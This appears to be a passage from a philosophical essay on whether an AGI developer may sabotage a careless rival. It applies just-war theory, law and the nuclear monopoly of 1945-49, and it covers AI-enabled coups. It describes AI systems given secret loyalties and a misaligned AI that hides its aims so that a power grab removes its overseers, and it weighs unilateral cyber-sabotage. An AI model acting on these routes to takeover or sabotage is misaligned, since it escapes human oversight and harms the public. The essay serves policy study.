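|---|---|---|
| Being to blame for it | Liable | Not liable |
| Choosing a foreseeably risky activity (McMahan) | Liable | Liable, but to a lesser degree |
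| Treating others as if they lacked a right that they have (Jonathan Quong) | Probably liable | Not liable, if careful AGI work is a justified practice |
| Being about to cause harm without a right to (Judith Jarvis Thomson) | Liable | Liable |

Force is therefore easier to justify against a careless rival, provided the company can tell it apart from a careful one. McMahan's critics object that people shouldn't lose their right to life because they took a small, foreseeable risk and had bad luck. This objection is weaker when the sabotage destroys only computer files, since less responsibility is needed to justify less harm.

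The same reasoning applies to the careful company, which is running a risky project of its own. McMahan describes a man who comes to a lonely house after his car breaks down. His identical twin, a murderer, has just escaped from prison, and the resident mistakes him for the twin and attacks him with a knife. The resident's mistake is reasonable, but most people think the visitor may defend himself, even by killing the resident. A company that attacked a safe project it mistook for an unsafe one would be in the resident's position. Its evidence might excuse the attack, but the safe project could still rightly resist.

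### Acting before the danger is imminent

An attack is pre-emptive if the threat is imminent and preventive if it is more distant. In March the rival is six months from finishing, so an attack then would be preventive.

Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, rejects preventive war because it kills soldiers who are not yet threatening anyone. But he allows a state to strike before an attack is imminent if it faces a "sufficient threat", which requires an evident intent to injure, active preparation that makes this intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. His example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops, closed an international waterway to Israeli ships and announced that its aim in a war would be Israel's destruction. Walzer thinks the attack was legitimate although Egypt probably did not intend to start the war.

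The careless rival meets the last condition and arguably part of the second, since it is actively preparing something dangerous, but it plainly fails the first. Walzer also would not count an ordinary military build-up as a threat unless it broke a formal or tacit limit. By analogy, racing to build AGI would not justify an attack, at least while no agreed limit forbids it.

McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, is more permissive in principle. He imagines a patient who will soon be temporarily paralysed and learns that an enemy plans to kill him in hospital. The police wrongly think the patient is delusional, and he has nowhere to hide. McMahan thinks the patient is permitted to kill the enemy now. The enemy is liable because he has already formed a plan that endangers the patient, and the evidence for the plan is strong.

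McMahan contrasts this with a five-year-old whose genes give him a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer. The child has done nothing wrong. If people may lock him up at all, it may only be as a kind of quarantine, and they must compensate him by making his life as normal and happy as they can. A developer that had obeyed every rule but, through bad luck, was about to finish an unsafe AGI might also be owed compensation. Whoever stopped it should pay for its losses and, if possible, let it resume its work later.

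McMahan also thinks an offence that would not justify war by itself can make a state liable to preventive force if the offence makes a future attack more likely. For instance, if Iraq had really kept weapons of mass destruction in 2003, it would have been breaking a ceasefire agreement and endangering its neighbours. This suggests that a treaty or law on AGI would restrain the developers who obeyed it and could also help justify force against those who broke it. A project that secretly exceeded an agreed limit on training would have committed the kind of offence McMahan describes.

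The reason for requiring the danger to be close in time is less clear. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues that the law should drop this requirement because it can forbid the only defence that would have worked. McMahan explains the requirement partly as a rule about evidence, since people can usually be surer about an attack in progress than about one next year. The requirement also leaves time for the police to act. Vergara goes further in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, distinguishing preemptive from preventive war by how certain the wrong is, regardless of when it would happen. Dipert (2021) likewise thinks the morality of both depends on how well the attacker can justify its belief in the threat.

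If the certainty of a threat matters more than its date, the company should act as late as it safely can. Between March and August it could learn whether the rival had redone its tests, and the rival's government might step in. The company would have a reason to attack earlier only if it was about to lose its chance to stop the project.

McMahan concludes that evidence will almost never be good enough to justify preventive war, because a state's behaviour depends on many leaders with conflicting aims. An AI project might be easier to judge in one respect, since inspectors could test the system itself. But they would need access to it, and a project that let them in might also accept their advice without being forced.

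### When milder means remain

Even someone liable to be harmed should not be harmed needlessly. Walzer prefers measures short of war whenever they are likely to achieve nearly the same result, though he thinks nobody can say in advance how long a state must try them.

The availability of milder means also lowers the risk that is acceptable in an attack. Suppose again that sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing the rival's AGI, and that an inspection and a government order could instead reduce the danger from the rival by 40%. The table shows how much risk of catastrophe the sabotage could carry before it made matters worse.

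| Chance that the rival's AGI causes a catastrophe | Acceptable risk from sabotage, if the alternative is nothing | Acceptable risk, if milder means would cut the danger by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 11% | 2% |
| 90% | 82% | 16% |

The acceptable risk rises steeply with the danger from the rival, but the milder alternative reduces it by about four-fifths in every row. These figures are only the points where total risk is equal. A lesser-evil justification for an attack that would harm innocent people needs a much larger benefit.

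Whether force is justified depends on who it harms as well as how much. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, discusses a victim who can either break an attacker's arm or use a defence that does a smaller harm to an innocent bystander. He thinks the victim should break the arm, because the attacker is liable to that harm. By the same reasoning, wiping one careless project's training run would be easier to justify than burning all GPUs, because most GPU owners have never tried to build an AGI. This would be true even if the project suffered more than any other GPU owner would.

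### Enormous stakes and tiny probabilities

Judging whether force is proportionate means weighing the harm it would do against the harm it would prevent, allowing for how likely each is. If the danger is human extinction, almost any force can seem proportionate.

Suppose a university laboratory has a one in a million chance of causing the extinction of eight billion people. That is 8,000 expected deaths, so an attack that killed 100 researchers and removed the risk would seem to save 7,900 lives. Counting future people makes the result far more extreme. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Nick Bostrom used a conservative figure of 10^16 future lives on Earth, which would make lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point worth a hundred million lives.

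Nobody can measure a one in a million chance for a system that does not exist yet, and the attack could also cause unlikely disasters. If it had a two in a million chance of starting a war that ended humanity, then by the same arithmetic it would be wrong. The answer depends on which unlikely disasters a person happens to think of, and someone who already wants to attack will think mostly of those the attack might prevent.

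Rivals could also use this argument against each other. McMahan makes a similar point about the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, which rested on Iraq's supposed weapons, its past wars and its threats. The United States also had weapons, had fought wars and had made threats, and no American official would have accepted that this gave Iraq a right to attack. If a one in a million chance of extinction justified force, every AGI project would have a right to sabotage every other one, including the careful company's.

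If anyone could show that one particular project, and not just AI in general, posed a one-in-ten danger, the case for stopping that project would be strong.

### What the law allows

A company has no legal right to sabotage another company's computers. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, with up to ten years in prison for a first offence. Members of Congress introduced a bill in 2017, and again in 2019, to let victims of hacking enter their attackers' computers. It did not pass, and it would not have helped a company whose rival had never attacked it. A defendant might plead necessity, but American courts generally expect the danger to be imminent and every lawful alternative to have failed.

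Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, and Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first against an imminent attack. McMahan says it is uncontroversial that preventive war is illegal, though Dipert doubts that it is clearly illegal in every case. Sabotage through computer networks may count as force if it does the kind of damage a bomb would, and even milder interference can violate another state's sovereignty.

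The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace before anyone has attacked. But the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could hardly act against a project that either of them protected. If a state directed a company to carry out an attack, the state would be responsible for it.

An illegal act can still be morally right. McMahan thinks there is a strong case that Israel's illegal strike on the Osirak reactor was legitimate, partly because he believed it caused no casualties. In fact, it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. But an illegal act also bypasses the courts and procedures that might have caught a mistake. If the careful company acted alone, it would accuse the other builder, judge the case and enforce the verdict itself.

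### Acting in an emergency without deciding the future

Nate Soares of MIRI accepts that a small group might have to act without anyone's permission. In "Don't leave your fingerprints on the future" (2022), he writes that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better. Because none exists, he thinks the duty to prevent a catastrophe falls to whoever can. He expects a committee to do badly, judging by how committee-driven institutions work today.

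But Soares also considers it a moral imperative that this group not decide humanity's future. He thinks its members should end the immediate danger, then leave the larger questions to a process that lets people's morals improve. He asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had been able to make their values permanent. He thinks it would be nearly as tragic if people did this today, even by a vote of all humanity.

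He gives three reasons why the handover could go well. Once nobody was about to destroy the world, people could take as long as they needed to plan it. He thinks a group that solved alignment would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that such people are more likely to want to give up their power. He also says that all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are already trying to avoid imposing their own values.

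The argument is weakest where it links solving alignment to giving up power. The researchers who solve alignment may not control the company, and its founders, investors or government might want something else. A scientist can also be very good at making an AI obey and still enjoy having power.

It would also be hard for the group to protect the future without shaping it, even if its members sincerely wanted to. They would have to decide which projects were dangerous, when the emergency was over and who would take part in the process afterwards, and each choice would have a large effect on the future. For example, a vote by states would give Iceland and India equal weight, while a vote by individuals would give India about 3,500 times as much.

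Defenders of this view sometimes compare the developer to a fire brigade, which does not hold a vote before putting out a fire. The comparison gives a good reason not to consult everyone during an emergency, but a fire brigade acts under laws passed beforehand and answers for its mistakes afterwards. The developer would have no such authority unless somebody granted it before March.

### How stopping rivals could turn into ruling

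A developer that could stop every AGI project in the world could probably do much more, because the hacking and surveillance this would take are also what someone would need to overthrow a government.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this might happen in their report "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025). People who seize power today need many helpers, and soldiers or officials can refuse. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

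- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which would pass unnoticed until an army or government depended on them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to an AI that is far better than anyone else at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design.

The careful company would already meet the last description in March, and a pivotal act would make that position permanent. The company's leaders might intend to go no further, but a later chief executive, a thief or the government could take control of the same system.

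Seizing power this way could also help a misaligned AI. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who use AI to take over have to trust it with power and can't easily use other people to control it. If the AI had been hiding its own aims, the people who took over would have removed everyone who might have stopped it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies write and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable models with several independent groups. They also want governments to oversee the leading projects more closely, set rules for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier.

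These safeguards conflict with a secret plan to stop rivals. A model that refused to help anyone seize power might also refuse to sabotage a foreign government's laboratory, and sharing the model would give others the means to resist. A company therefore could not easily adopt the safeguards and still be able to carry out a pivotal act alone.

### Whether limits on the developer would be enough

In an emergency, a consul in ancient Rome could appoint a dictator on the advice of the Senate. The dictator usually received one task and served for no more than six months. The arrangement worked fairly well for about three centuries. It failed in the first century BC, when generals commanded armies loyal to them personally. Sulla took the office without a time limit, and Caesar eventually held it for life.

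A developer could accept limits on its use of force. It might promise to act only with outside permission, stop only the careless rival, give up its powers after a year and then hand its AGI to somebody else. Each limit would help only if the developer could not remove it.

A narrow task reduces harm to bystanders the most, because it leaves safe projects alone. But narrow orders would not make the system less capable, and its owner could give it new orders the next day. A time limit is hard to reconcile with the need for lasting surveillance, since there would be some new project to worry about at every deadline. The limit would be effective only if someone outside the company held keys that the system needed to run.

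Requiring outside permission would answer the objection that the company is judging its competitors. A law could require a court and a committee of the legislature to agree before any attack, and could give both access to independent testers. This seems the best of the four safeguards against an honest mistake. It would work poorly if only the company's own government had to give permission, because that government might want the attack for its own advantage and people in other countries would have no say.

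If the company handed control to its own government, that government would gain a dangerous advantage over all others. An international body would be fairer, but states would first have to create it and agree on its powers. The rival's government would also ask why it should submit before the company disarmed. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the same question in their 1946 negotiations over nuclear weapons.

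### When one country had the only bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Some Americans wanted to use those four years to prevent a Soviet bomb. In January 1946 Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any other country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally.

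The government tried an agreement first. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. Inspectors would look for violations, and no country could veto punishment for them. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs before setting up any controls, and it refused to give up its veto. In its view, the plan would have opened its territory to inspectors while the Americans kept their weapons and their knowledge of how to make them. Ten countries on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Security Council never adopted it. Meanwhile, Congress had passed a law that stopped the government from sharing nuclear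 secrets even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell feared that a war between two nuclear powers would destroy civilisation. He wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war while only the West had the bomb, to make the Soviets accept international control of nuclear weapons. He thought their leaders would probably give way. Newspapers reported a speech he gave in November 1948 as a call for immediate war, which he disputed. For years he denied having supported even the threat. In 1959, when he was campaigning for nuclear disarmament, he admitted in a BBC interview that he had supported it and said he did not repent. He added that a threat is useless unless one is prepared to carry it out.

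President Truman never made such a threat. There were moral objections, and in 1950 he publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators. But there were also practical reasons:

- The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948.
- American intelligence knew little about where the Soviet nuclear plants were.
- Officials thought they had more time. In September 1949, after the Soviet test but before Truman announced it, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.
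- The Soviet army could have overrun western Europe in response.

In May 1949 an American military study estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. So the American atomic monopoly was much less decisive than it looked.

Truman's restraint looks wise because no nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since the Soviet test, but this does not prove that Russell exaggerated the danger. Even if the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% every year, there would have been a 46% chance of getting through 77 years without one. However, starting a war in 1948 would certainly have killed millions of people, to prevent a war that might never have come.

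The comparison with AGI favours restraint because Truman was an elected president with legal command of an army, and the company has no such authority. But it also favours action, because a Soviet bomb could destroy a city only if someone ordered its use, and the threat of retaliation gave Soviet leaders good reason not to order it. An unsafe AGI might attack without orders and might not be deterred by that threat.

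A company with an AGI might also find its rivals' data centres more easily than American spies found Soviet reactors, and it might disable them without killing anyone. Most of the practical reasons that held Truman back would then not apply. Only scruples would restrain the company's leaders, unless someone outside the company could stop its system.
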